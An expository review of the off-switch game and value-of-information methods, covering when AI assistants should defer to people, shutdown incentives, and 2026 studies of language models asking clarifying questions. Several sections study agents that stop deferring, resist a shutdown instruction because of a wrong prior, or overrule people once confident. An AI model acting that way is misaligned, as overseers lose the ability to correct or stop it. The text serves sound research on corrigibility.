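A perfectly rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so proposing the action is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, its average is never less than E[U], the value of acting, or 0, the value of doing nothing. If U could be either positive or negative, proposing the action is strictly better than both.

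*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice, whose utility for it is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking it outright is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice agrees with probability 0.6, and the hotel is then worth 30 to her on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, Rob is 90 per cent sure that she wants the hotel, but asking is still slightly better, because it is worth 40.5 and booking outright is worth 40.

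An agent with nothing more to learn needs only the mean utilities, as the previous section showed. Here the spread of possible utilities matters too, because the person's decision depends on U. If lightning switched the robot off at random, waiting would yield U or 0 regardless of which was better, so on average it could never beat the better of acting and doing nothing.

### How many mistakes the agent can tolerate

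Suppose U has a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The value of deferring to a perfectly rational person is then

E[max(U, 0)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the area under it to the left of a given point. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, this is 1 × 0.691 + 2 × 0.352 = 1.40, compared with 1 for acting.

Real people sometimes allow a harmful action or stop a good one. A person who always decided wrongly would let the action go ahead only when U was negative, which would be worth 1 − 1.40 = −0.40 on average. If she decides wrongly with probability ε, deferring is worth 1.40 − 1.79ε. This is more than 1 when ε is below 22 per cent.

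| Standard deviation of U (mean 1) | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a rational person | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.40 | 22% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.08 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.004 | 0.4% |

The tolerable error rate also depends on the mean. In the patient's case, the expected advantage of the aggressive treatment is tiny compared with the uncertainty about it, so letting her decide would be worthwhile even if she chose wrongly 42 per cent of the time.

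These figures assume that large mistakes are as likely as small ones. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) gives a general solution for any distribution of beliefs and irrationality, and finds that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics. It treats an irrational person as someone who picks the worse option, which Benavoli and colleagues consider unrealistic. People are more likely to choose wrongly when the options are close in value. Suppose the person misjudges U by a Gaussian error and allows the action if her estimate is positive. Deferring is then worthwhile up to an overall error rate of about 31 per cent when σ is 2 and 16 per cent when σ is 1, because most of her mistakes lose little utility.

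Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for a Gaussian U that separates what the agent gains from deferring and what it loses:

gain from deferring = σ² × (average responsiveness) − |μ| × (probability of being overruled)

Responsiveness is how much the person's chance of allowing the action rises for each unit of U. The second term is what the agent would lose if the person overruled its best guess at random. If μ is 1, σ is 2 and the person's error has a standard deviation of 1, the gain is 4 × 0.161 − 1 × 0.327 = 0.32. Their example of a person the agent should not defer to is a toddler travelling alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler's use of an off switch would be weak evidence that the car was driving badly.

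An agent that is too uncertain treats good evidence about a customer as noise and proposes worse actions, although the formula might suggest making the agent as uncertain as possible. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the customer's average utility was highest when the agent's variance matched that of the correct posterior. Adding uncertainty beyond that point strengthened the incentive to defer but lowered the utility, and the loss was greater when the agent had more actions to choose from.

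### Why the agent has to model its uncertainty

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the agent a distribution over U without saying where it came from. Benavoli and colleagues have the agent learn the distribution. The person first sends the agent a set of comparisons between options. The agent fits a Gaussian process to these comparisons, then considers replacing the status quo with a new option. It can make the change, do nothing, or let the person decide. The person is boundedly rational, so her comparisons and her final decision both contain noise.

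| | Agent certain of the person's utilities | Agent uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational person | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is best |
| Boundedly rational person | Deferring is never best | Deferring is best if the uncertainty is large enough relative to the noise |

The lower left cell shows the central result. If an agent is certain that U is 1 and the person makes mistakes 5 per cent of the time, it expects 0.95 from deferring and 1 from acting. The agent must therefore model its uncertainty to remain under the person's supervision, though this is not sufficient. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) contains an earlier proof of the same result.

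An agent that relies on a neural network's single estimate of each utility behaves as if it had perfect knowledge, even if the estimates are poor. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 people who each supplied 30 noisy comparisons. An agent that used only the most probable utility function never deferred. Three agents that computed the posterior in different ways, two of them by rough approximation, made similar decisions. The test favoured these methods because the simulated utility functions also came from a Gaussian process.

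Having to respond may also lower the person's utility. If it does so by 0.1, the agent in the Gaussian example should still ask when σ is 2, but not when σ is 1, because the gain from asking is then only 0.08. An agent that is certain of the person's utilities gains nothing from asking, so any such loss is enough to stop it from deferring, even to a perfectly rational person.

### Options a person cannot compare

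The results so far assume that the person has a single utility function. Benavoli and colleagues also consider someone with two, such as one for length of life and one for comfort, and no fixed way of trading them off. If an interviewer makes her choose between the aggressive and gentle treatments, she has to weigh length of life against comfort, and may do it differently each time.

Suppose the weight she puts on length of life varies around 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.1. She picks the aggressive treatment whenever the weight is above 0.5, which is about 69 per cent of the time, and the gentle one otherwise. If one treatment were better for both length and comfort, she would choose it every time.

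Her choices are consistent with two stable utility functions, but the 31 per cent look like mistakes to an agent that assumes she has only one. Benavoli and colleagues prove that her answers approximately follow a probit model, with more noise when the two utility functions disagree more. An agent that is certain of the averaged utility function will then never let her decide. An agent that models its uncertainty may still let her decide, but it will undervalue her decision if it counts her changes of mind as errors.

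For this reason, they object to the usual way of training language models, in which annotators must prefer one of two answers. They propose letting people say that they can't compare two options, and having the agent learn several utility functions. One option then beats another only if it is better according to all of them. If the person is rational, no alternative beats deferring to them in this sense, even if the agent is certain.

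This guarantee is weaker than the original, because acting without asking may also be unbeaten. Benavoli and colleagues say the agent remains undecided in such cases and takes no action. That default is sensible, but it is an extra rule that doesn't follow from comparing the options.

### What happens when the agent becomes certain

As an agent learns more about someone, it has less reason to defer to them. In the Gaussian table, reducing the standard deviation from 2 to 0.5 lowers the tolerable error rate from 22 per cent to 0.4 per cent. Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that this can become a problem long before the agent has finished learning.

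Suppose two utility functions are equally probable, and the agent's best compromise scores 0.5 under both. The person knows which function is right and would score 0.7 without the agent, so the agent should let the person switch it off. But if the agent expects to learn the right function by continuing to observe the person, and then to score 0.9, it has reason to stay on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their game, in which the agent's only source of information is the person's decision about the switch.

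Convincing the agent that it can't learn any more would not make it leave the decision to the person. The agent defers because it believes that what people do depends on what they want, and the same belief lets it learn by watching them. If some uncertainty is impossible to resolve, the agent averages over it and acts as if it had a single known utility function.

One reply is that an agent that has learned the right utility function no longer needs to defer, because it already does what the person wants. On this view, the danger is that the agent becomes certain of the wrong function. Arbital largely agrees that a prior sure to lead to the right values would solve the problem, but says nobody knows how to write one. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents this as a dispute between Russell's research centre at Berkeley and the Machine Intelligence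 Research Institute, which raised the objection. Its example is an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. Such an agent might well ask people which colour they prefer, but no answer would make it reconsider making paperclips.

Another reply is that the agent may not become completely certain for a long time, and until then its uncertainty gives it a reason to defer. How much this helps depends on whether the agent can foresee what it will learn and whether it can learn as much by asking as by going ahead.

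### A wrong prior

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how one programming error can remove an agent's incentive to defer. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which the agent pursues a reward that only the person knows. In Carey's example, the agent chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, making the agent believe the risky option is worth 2 + 52θ.

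The faulty agent rates the risky option higher whatever θ is, so nothing the person says about θ changes its choice, and neither does an instruction to shut down. In 5 per cent of cases, the agent is faulty and θ is 1, and the person loses 50. These cases lower the average by 2.5, while the other 95 per cent can add at most 1.9, so her expected payoff is negative whatever she does. If the programmers instead make the agent obey a shutdown instruction regardless of its beliefs, she can ask for the safe option and shut the agent down if it does anything else. Her expected payoff is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

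Hard-coding the rule fails in some of Carey's variants, because the agent may still have an incentive to interfere with it. Carey therefore recommends a small, verified shutdown module that the agent has no reason to remove or ignore, even if the agent's prior or reward function is wrong. The designers would still have to get the module right, but that is much less than getting a complete prior over human values right.

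A prior can also be overconfident without containing a bug. In the hotel example with a range of −10 to 90, Neth calculates that Rob should book without asking if Alice's answer is misleading more than about 1.2 per cent of the time. If the error rate is 2 per cent and Rob asks anyway, there is still a 16 per cent chance that Alice wants the hotel when she says no. Failing to book a hotel she wants lowers her utility by 45 on average, whereas booking one she doesn't want lowers it by 5, so Rob's best estimate still favours booking.

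Neth concludes that an agent can value information from people without deferring to them. Listening to Alice and then deciding is never worse for Rob than booking at once, if listening is free. Deferring means doing what she says even when Rob thinks she is probably mistaken about what she wants, or has expressed it badly.

An agent isn't always wrong to overrule someone. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a result by Smitha Milli and colleagues that an agent with a good model of an imperfect person can serve her better by acting on her underlying preferences than by obeying her. Neth accepts Rob's reasoning if Rob's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, and a correct prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard to specify. Tests can detect some wrong priors, but an agent that has already stopped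 deferring to people gives them less chance to correct it.

Neth also points out that the argument for deferring assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. Under some cautious decision rules, which give extra weight to the worst cases, an agent may refuse free information because it might be misled. Benavoli and colleagues reply to such criticisms that approximate updating is still much better than ignoring uncertainty, but they agree that it is an open question whether an AI would keep updating on what people tell it.

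### Private information

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that always deferring to the person may not be best, even when the person is perfectly rational.

In their example, an agent has some code that should delete a user's files. The user knows whether she has the old or the new version of the operating system, and the agent knows which version the code is meant for. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

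| Value of running the code | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always asks, a user with version 1.0 refuses, because the code is worth −1 to her on average, and a user with version 2.0 agrees. The average value over all four cases is 1. If the agent instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 7/4, because the user can infer from the question that the code is new and so refuses exactly when it would crash her computer.

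Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other side knows, that side can make the decision. When each side knows something relevant that the other doesn't, giving the person more information can make the agent defer less. In another version of the example, the agent always asks when the user knows only the first digit of her version number. When she knows the full number, the best plan is for the agent to run one type of code without asking, and the average value rises from 1 to 4/3.

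If the agent can tell the user everything it has observed, always deferring is an optimal policy. In the first example, the user would then run the code only when it worked, for an average payoff of 2. But Garber and colleagues show that communicating through a channel too narrow for the agent's full report can make the agent defer less, because it changes which plans the agent and user can coordinate on.

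In these examples the agent acts alone only when this benefits the person, because both have the same payoffs. But she may be unable to tell such an agent from one with a wrong utility function. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent shuts down when it should if certain conditions hold, including that the agent knows what the person has observed. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the agent's and the person's beliefs undermine their guarantee, and leave the problem to future work.

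### Giving the person's instruction priority

An alternative is to make compliance part of the agent's objective rather than rely on uncertainty alone. The simplest way is to add a bonus for obeying a shutdown instruction. Suppose the bonus is 10 and finishing a task is worth 1. The agent obeys if it has five tasks left but continues if it has eleven. Any finite bonus can be outweighed in this way if the number of tasks has no limit.

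Benavoli and colleagues instead propose a lexicographic utility function, under which the agent first compares options by whether they comply with the instruction and considers the tasks only to break ties. No number of tasks can then outweigh the instruction. Such preferences violate the continuity condition in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, so no single number for each outcome can represent them. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also ranks safety objectives above the task and applies the idea to an adapted version of the game with private information.

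Strict priorities are hard to apply when outcomes are uncertain. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so an agent that put avoiding deaths above everything else might refuse to drive. Benavoli and colleagues argue that a shutdown instruction is a better candidate for absolute priority because its meaning is fairly clear and engineers can prepare a safe state for the system to enter. For example, an aircraft's autopilot can hand control to a qualified pilot.

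## Deciding which question to ask next and when to stop

In the off-switch game, the person either makes the whole decision or has no part in it. An agent can also ask her something narrower, learn a little about her utility function, and then decide. Answering takes time and effort, so before asking, the agent should estimate how much the answer would improve its decision. This expected improvement is the question's value of information (VOI):

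VOI(q) = Σ P(answer | q) × [highest average utility after that answer] − [highest average utility now]

In the flight example, with probabilities of 0.6 for u1 and 0.4 for u2, the best booking without further information is flight C, worth 420 dollars on average. Suppose the agent can first ask the customer whether she prefers B or C. People with u1 pick C nine times in ten. The two flights are closer in value under u2, so people with u2 pick B only eight times in ten.

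| Answer | Probability of answer | Probability of u1 afterwards | Best booking | Its average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers C | 0.62 | 0.87 | A | 394 |
| Prefers B | 0.38 | 0.16 | B | 579 |

The average over the two answers is 0.62 × 394 + 0.38 × 579 = 464 dollars. So the question is worth 44 dollars, and the agent should ask it if answering costs the customer less than that. If she says she prefers C to B, the agent should book A, because her answer is evidence for u1, and A is the best flight under u1.

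The choice between A and C from the first section is a better question. If the answers are 90 per cent reliable under both functions, asking it raises the average to 476 dollars, so the question is worth 56 dollars. A question that always revealed the true function would be worth 80 dollars, because the agent could then book the best flight every time, for an average of 500 dollars. No series of questions could be worth more than that 80 dollars, which is the expected loss from booking C straight away.

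Before subtracting the cost of asking, the value of information is never negative, because the agent can ignore the answer and book what it would have booked anyway. But the value is often zero. Asking whether the customer likes a window seat may remove much of the uncertainty about her tastes, but it is useless if all three flights have window seats available. An answer about relevant tastes can also be too weak to change the booking. Suppose people with u1 say yes to a question 60 per cent of the time and people with u2 say yes 40 per cent of the time. A yes raises the probability of u1 to 0.69 and a no lowers it to 0.50. Flight C is the best booking after either answer, so the question is worth nothing.

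### Asking until the expected loss is small

Chajewska and colleagues built a complete interview around this quantity. In their problem the agent chooses a strategy, such as having amniocentesis and ending the pregnancy only if the result shows an abnormality. The agent starts from a prior learned from other patients and repeats four steps:

1. Find the strategy with the highest average utility under the current distribution.
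2. Estimate its expected loss. If this is below a threshold set in advance, recommend the strategy and stop.
3. Otherwise, compare the possible standard gamble questions and ask the one with the highest value of information.
4. Update the distribution on the answer and return to the first step.

Unlike an interviewer using the ordinary standard gamble, the agent is not trying to measure any utility exactly. It often switches to a different outcome from one question to the next, and it may never ask about outcomes that could not affect the recommendation.

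The threshold in step 2 limits the loss from stopping too soon, but it doesn't depend on whether another question would help. Suppose the customer has picked A over C and the agent is about to book A. The probability of u2 is now 0.07, and the expected loss is 21 dollars. A second question with the same reliability would be worth only 6 dollars. An agent with a threshold of 20 dollars would ask it, even if answering cost the customer 10 dollars. Chajewska and colleagues point out that it is easy to subtract a cost from each question's value. The cost could be higher for questions close to the person's break-even point, which are hard to answer, and lower for a second question in a row about the same outcome, since she already has it in mind.

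### Why only the ties matter

A standard gamble question can use any probability between 0 and 1, so the agent has infinitely many questions to compare. Chajewska and colleagues proved that it needs to check only a few of them.

The two treatments from the section on choosing an action have expected utilities of 0.6 for X and 0.2 + 0.7u for Y, where u is the patient's utility for a partial recovery. If u is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, its mean is 0.5, so Y averages 0.55 and the agent favours X. The agent can ask whether u is above some threshold s, and we assume for now that the answers contain no mistakes.

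| Threshold s | Choice if u is above s | Choice if u is below s | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | X | X | 0 |
| 0.3 | Y | X | 0.039 |
| 0.5 | Y | X | 0.063 |
| 0.571 | Y | X | 0.064 |
| 0.8 | Y | X | 0.046 |

The best threshold is 0.571, the value of u at which X and Y are equally good. With a threshold of 0.5, patients whose u lies between 0.5 and 0.571 say "above" and get Y, though X would suit them slightly better. Raising the threshold to 0.571 gives those patients X and changes nothing for anyone else. A threshold above 0.571 would give X to some patients who would do better with Y. The same reasoning applies to any two strategies the agent would choose after the two answers, so the most valuable threshold is always at a value of u where the two are equally good. If patients answer wrongly 10 per cent of the time whatever their utility, the value of the best question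 falls from 0.064 to 0.046, but its threshold stays at 0.571.

If the utilities are independent, each strategy's expected utility is a straight line when plotted against the utility the question asks about. Two strategies tie where their lines cross, and with m strategies the number of crossings can grow with the square of m. But as the threshold rises, the average utility of the people below it rises, and so does the average of those above it. Each strategy can therefore be the best choice after a "below" answer over at most one range of thresholds, and the same is true after an "above" answer. That leaves at most 2m − 1 thresholds to check.

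Here m is the number of strategies that are best for at least one value of the utility in question, and it is at most the number of nodes in the decision tree. Suppose a test has ten possible results, each followed by a choice between two actions. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 strategies, but the tree has one node for the test result, ten for the choices and twenty for the outcomes, so at most 31 strategies are worth considering for each question.

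### Correlated utilities and mixtures

If the utilities are correlated and jointly Gaussian, the expected value of every other utility is a linear function of the one the question asks about, so each strategy's expected utility is still a straight line, but with a different slope.

The utilities of the two miscarriage outcomes from earlier have equal standard deviations and a correlation of 0.8. Suppose a strategy leads to each outcome with probability 1/2. If the utilities were independent, raising the estimate of the first by 0.1 would raise the strategy's expected utility by 0.05. With the correlation, the estimate of the second also rises by 0.08, so the strategy's expected utility rises by 0.09, and asking about the first outcome is almost as useful as asking about both.

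The lines become curves if the distribution is a mixture of Gaussians or a single Gaussian that earlier answers have truncated. So Chajewska and colleagues choose each question as if the current distribution were one untruncated Gaussian.

For the seriously ill patient, the prior over w, her weight on living longer, has two humps. The true mixture and a single Gaussian with the same mean and variance both lead the agent to ask whether w is above 0.5, where the aggressive and gentle treatments tie. Under the mixture, an error-free answer is worth 0.151, nearly all of the 0.154 that perfect knowledge of her preferences would be worth. Under the single Gaussian, the answer's estimated value is only 0.123, because that distribution puts too much probability near the middle. With several correlated utilities and types of patient who differ in more than one way, using a single Gaussian could also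 lead the agent to ask the wrong question.

### The test on 51 women

Chajewska and colleagues tested the method on the prenatal-testing decision with the 51 complete utility functions from San Francisco. They used five-fold cross-validation, dividing the women into five groups, learning the prior from four and testing on the fifth, and repeating this until every group had been the test group. They ran the test separately for each possible age of the mother, using all the women each time. The ranges below cover the different ages.

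| | Looser threshold | Tighter threshold (0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3 to 3.9 | 5.9 to 9.0 |
| Fewest and most questions | 2 and 16 | 3 and 16 |
| Average utility loss | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.001 to 0.015 |
| Worst utility loss | 0.28 | 0.087 |

(The standard deviations printed with these results can't be right. For the number of questions at the looser threshold they are 13 to 14.7, but no set of numbers between 2 and 16 can have a standard deviation above 7.)

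A full interview would take more than six hours, so making a good recommendation after two to nine questions saves a lot of time. An earlier method for the same decision, which Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues published in 1998, needed more questions. Its average loss was about the same as the newer method's with the looser threshold and much higher than the newer method's with the tighter one. The earlier method also gave no estimate of the loss for the final recommendation.

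The worst cases are less reassuring, because a loss of 0.28 on the scale from the woman's death to a healthy pregnancy is equivalent to shifting 28 percentage points of probability from the best outcome to the worst. The stopping rule limits only the loss that the agent expects given its distribution, so a woman unlike the others in the database can lose much more. The tighter threshold cut the worst loss by more than two-thirds and required about four or five extra questions on average, which seems worthwhile for such an important decision.

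The agent's questions were also easy to answer. The probability in the first question was on average 0.41 away from the woman's break-even point. This distance fell to 0.21 for the second question and 0.13 for the third, and averaged 0.21 over twenty questions. People make most of their mistakes close to the break-even point, so this gives the agent an advantage over a standard interview, which has to finish with questions near that point.

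The answers in this test came from utilities that the women had stated in an earlier study, so nobody got tired, misunderstood a gamble or changed her mind. Because the prior was a single Gaussian with no correlations, the agent learned nothing about other outcomes from an answer about one, and there were no types of patient to tell apart. The results are therefore good evidence for choosing questions by value of information, but they provide no evidence that a mixture prior helps. With a correlated prior, the agent should need fewer questions if the correlations are real, but it could stop the interview too early if they are an accident of a small sample.

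### Questions that are worthless one at a time

The agent values each question as if it had to decide immediately after the answer. Chajewska and colleagues call the full calculation, which considers all future combinations of questions and answers, intractable. Valuing questions one at a time can make the agent stop asking too soon.

The weak question about the flights was worth nothing because C remained the best booking after either answer. Suppose there are two such questions, with independent answers. If the customer says yes to both, the probability of u1 rises to 0.77 and the agent should book A. Booking A in that case raises the average value over all possible answers from 420 to 425.60 dollars, so the pair is worth 5.60 dollars even though each question alone is worth nothing. If each question costs 2 dollars, the best plan is to ask the first and then ask the second only if the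 customer says yes. The expected cost is about 3 dollars, leaving a gain of 2.56 dollars. An agent that looks only one question ahead misses this gain because it never asks the first question.

In 2002, Boutilier gave a starker example with seven outcomes, six of them arranged in a ring. The user likes two neighbouring outcomes in the ring and values each at between 0.9 and 1. She values the other four at no more than 0.1. The agent doesn't know which of the six neighbouring pairs she likes. It can gamble on any pair, getting either outcome with equal probability, or choose the safe seventh outcome, worth about 0.75.

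Before the agent asks anything, a gamble is worth 0.35. If the agent learns that the user likes outcome 1, her other favourite could be 2 or 6, so the gamble on outcomes 1 and 2 is worth 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.725, which is still less than the safe option's 0.75. If she dislikes outcome 1, the best gamble is worth even less. No single answer would change the agent's choice, so an agent that looks one question ahead takes the safe option without asking anything.

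Once the agent learns that she likes outcome 1, one more question would identify the pair and let it choose a gamble worth 0.95. If her answers are error-free, the agent can always find the right pair with two or three questions, 2.67 on average. At Boutilier's cost of 0.02 per question, the net value is about 0.90 instead of 0.75.

### Planning the whole interview

Boutilier's remedy was to treat the interview as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for making a series of decisions when the true state of the world is hidden. Here the hidden state is the user's utility function, which stays the same throughout. At each step the agent can ask a question, which has a cost and produces a possibly mistaken answer, or make a final decision, which ends the process. If P is the agent's current distribution over utility functions, the value of being in that position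 is

V(P) = the larger of: max EU(d, P), and max [−c(q) + γ Σ Pr(r | q, P) × V(Pᵣ)]

The first maximum covers every final decision d. The second covers every question q, where c(q) is its cost, r a possible answer and Pᵣ the distribution after that answer. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and a smaller γ gives less weight to results that take more questions to reach. V appears on both sides because the formula includes the value of later questions. The agent stops when a final decision is worth at least as much as the best question, so it needs no separate threshold for the expected loss.

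The model also allows for mistaken answers: if answers are unreliable, the agent may ask about the same utility again, provided the improvement is worth another question. The agent can do most of the calculation before any user arrives, for every distribution it might later have, whereas Chajewska and colleagues' agent calculates during the interview.

The difficulty is that V is a function of a whole probability distribution, and has no convenient formula. Boutilier approximated the value of each type of question with a quadratic function, and trained it by repeatedly comparing the two sides of the equation at randomly chosen distributions. To save work, he did this only for distributions with a single component, such as one uniform density, although the agent's distribution becomes a mixture of many components after a few answers. His Proposition 1 was meant to bridge the gap. It states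 that the value of asking a question under a mixture is the weighted average of its values under the components:

Q(α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂) = α₁Q(θ₁) + α₂Q(θ₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are components, α₁ and α₂ are their weights, and Q is the value of asking the question and then acting as well as possible.

This equality holds for a fixed final decision, whose expected utility is a plain average, but not in general. The agent chooses its later actions, and under a mixture it has to choose them without knowing which component is the true one. If it knew the component, it could choose at least as well, so the weighted average on the right is an upper bound. This means V is a convex function of the distribution, which is a standard property of POMDPs. Boutilier's proof uses this equality when it replaces V of a mixture with the weighted average of V for its components, so the proof fails at that step.

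The flight example shows how much this can matter. Here the two components are "certainly u1" and "certainly u2". An agent that knew the component would book the best flight, worth 400 or 650 dollars, and would gain nothing from a question. The proposition therefore values every question at 0.6 × 400 + 0.4 × 650 = 500 dollars minus its cost. Asking the customer to choose between A and C actually raises the value to only 476 dollars, and asking her favourite colour leaves it at 420. An agent that used the formula would ask about her favourite colour as long as the question cost less than 80 dollars.

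In the example with seven outcomes, the formula also puts the value of any question at about 0.93 or slightly more, well above the 0.75 for the safe option. The agent would correctly start asking questions, but it would have almost no basis for choosing useful questions over useless ones. Boutilier reports that his program often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions. He blames the rough quadratic approximation, which may be part of the reason, but the upper bound would produce the same behaviour even with perfect values for each component. He made the program ask only questions for which both answers were reasonably likely, which rules out many of the useless ones.

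The error affects only the shortcut for mixtures, not the POMDP itself. For a small problem, an agent can expand the tree of questions and answers and calculate V directly, as in the flight and seven-outcome examples. For a larger one, it could train the approximation on mixtures as well as single components.

Boutilier's experiments were preliminary. In the smallest problem, with four outcomes and six decisions, the two sides of the equation differed by about 2.5 per cent on average after training. A small gap shows only that the approximation is consistent with itself. The main part of the training took about 3.3 hours on a computer of the time, and the agent could then choose its next action in a few hundredths of a second. He also tried a problem with 20 outcomes and one with four simultaneous auctions and 81 possible combinations of bids. He didn't report how much utility users gained,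 or a full comparison with looking one question ahead.

### Language models that ask before acting

Requests to a language model usually leave something out. "Book a flight to London" gives no budget, departure time or limit on stops, so an assistant has to guess or ask. In several studies from 2026, the assistant chooses between guessing and asking by value of information. The language model supplies the parts that earlier work took from a database, such as the list of possible intentions and the probability of each answer.

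In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have the model state a probability for each thing the user might want, simulate the answers to each question on a prepared list, and restate its probabilities after each simulated answer. The model asks the question with the highest value after subtracting a fixed penalty for asking, and acts when no question's value exceeds that penalty. They tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on a guessing game with 100 animals, diagnosis from a list of 15 diseases, flight recommendations, and online shopping with details removed from the request. They compared it with asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model judge whether it needed more information, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold.

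The value-of-information rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The comparison favored the alternatives, because the researchers tuned them separately for each condition, while the rule had nothing to tune. The table gives the net rewards for Gemini on animals and diseases together, where a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correctly identified animal.

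| Cost per question | Value of information | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

With the largest penalty for asking questions, asking none would have been best. An agent with accurate probabilities should do at least as well on average as it would by acting immediately, so the negative reward suggests that the model's estimates of how much its questions would help were too high. Dong and colleagues found that the model's probabilities were fairly accurate for animals but less so for diseases.

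A fixed confidence threshold also fails because it makes the agent seek the same certainty whether a mistake loses one point or ten, even though the value of a question is proportional to what is at stake.

Guessing games also show the weakness of looking only one question ahead. Suppose all 100 animals are equally likely and a correct guess is worth 1. A guess without any question is right 1 per cent of the time. If a yes-or-no question divides the animals into two groups of 50, the guess afterwards is right 2 per cent of the time. Asking whether the animal is the zebra also raises the figure to 2 per cent, because there is a 1 per cent chance of a yes, which makes the guess certain, and a 99 per cent chance of a no, which leaves a 1-in-99 guess. An exact one-step calculation therefore gives both questions a value of 0.01, although the first is a far better start. If each question reduced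 the payoff by 0.05, a system using this calculation would ask neither.

Information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty measured by entropy, does distinguish them. The even split provides one bit and the zebra question only 0.08. Learning which animal it is and making a good decision are the same goal in this game but not in most problems, where an agent that maximises information gain may ask about preferences that don't affect its choice.

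Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) compared the two criteria in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Their system, REVOIR, has a language model list several possible intentions behind a request and score how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then proposes clarifying questions, simulates the user's answers, and compares the expected quality of its response with and without asking. On 2,000 ambiguous factual questions, a version that maximised information gain gave answers of similar quality when the assistant's answer was final. With GPT-5.4-mini, that version and another that kept asking until its uncertainty fell below a threshold asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions as REVOIR.

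The second test used a simulated kitchen, where an assistant prepares a meal for someone with unstated preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first.

| Method | Preferences satisfied |
|---|---|
| REVOIR, no example users | 49.5% to 51.5% |
| REVOIR, with example users | 56.0% to 58.8% |
| Model fine-tuned to ask questions | about 44% |

With example users in its prompt, REVOIR asked about a fifth as many questions as the fine-tuned model. Without them, it performed nearly as well as an assistant that asked at every opportunity, while asking about one-eleventh as many questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set a very small penalty for each question in this test, so REVOIR stopped mainly because it estimated that further answers would make almost no difference. The comparison isn't entirely even. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it began cooking, which put it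 at a disadvantage, but it could plan with the benchmark's own scoring rule, applied to its estimates of the user's preferences.

They also let users correct the assistant after it had acted, a possibility most earlier work ignored. Suppose the customer in the flight example sees the booking and can switch to her favourite flight for a fee of 20 dollars. If the agent books A without asking, only customers with u2 switch, and the average value is 492 dollars. Asking about A and C first raises this to 498 dollars, so the question is now worth 6 dollars, down from 56 when the booking was final.

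On the ambiguous factual questions, with a small Llama model, REVOIR was the only method for which allowing corrections reduced the total clarification users provided, counting both answers and corrections. Models that reasoned at length without an explicit calculation asked very few questions, and raising their reasoning effort beyond a low level did not make them ask more. They seem to have used the extra reasoning to improve an answer to their first interpretation of the question.

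An assistant that offers help without a request can also wait instead of asking a question. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes silence, questions, suggestions and actions as options in a single POMDP, since an agent that stays silent can keep observing. The survey keeps the user's permission out of the probability distribution. An agent may estimate what a user would like, but it should act on her accounts or files only if she has verifiably authorised it, however likely it seems that she would agree.

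All these assistants estimate the value of a question while talking to the user. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, instead trained a model to ask valuable questions without calculating their value each time. They split very detailed image descriptions into separate details, removed some from each description, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. The assistant, a version of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3, questioned a simulated user who knew the full description but answered only what it asked. Some simulated users were impatient and ended the conversation early.

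The reward was the share of the missing details that appeared in the assistant's final description. The details can be weighted by importance. If the missing details have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the assistant recovers the first and the last, it scores 0.7. With equal weights it would score 0.67, but the two scoring methods ranked the assistants in the same order. Because the reward comes at the end of the conversation, the model can learn to ask a question that is useful only in combination with a later one. This kind of training can therefore avoid the limits of looking only one step ahead.

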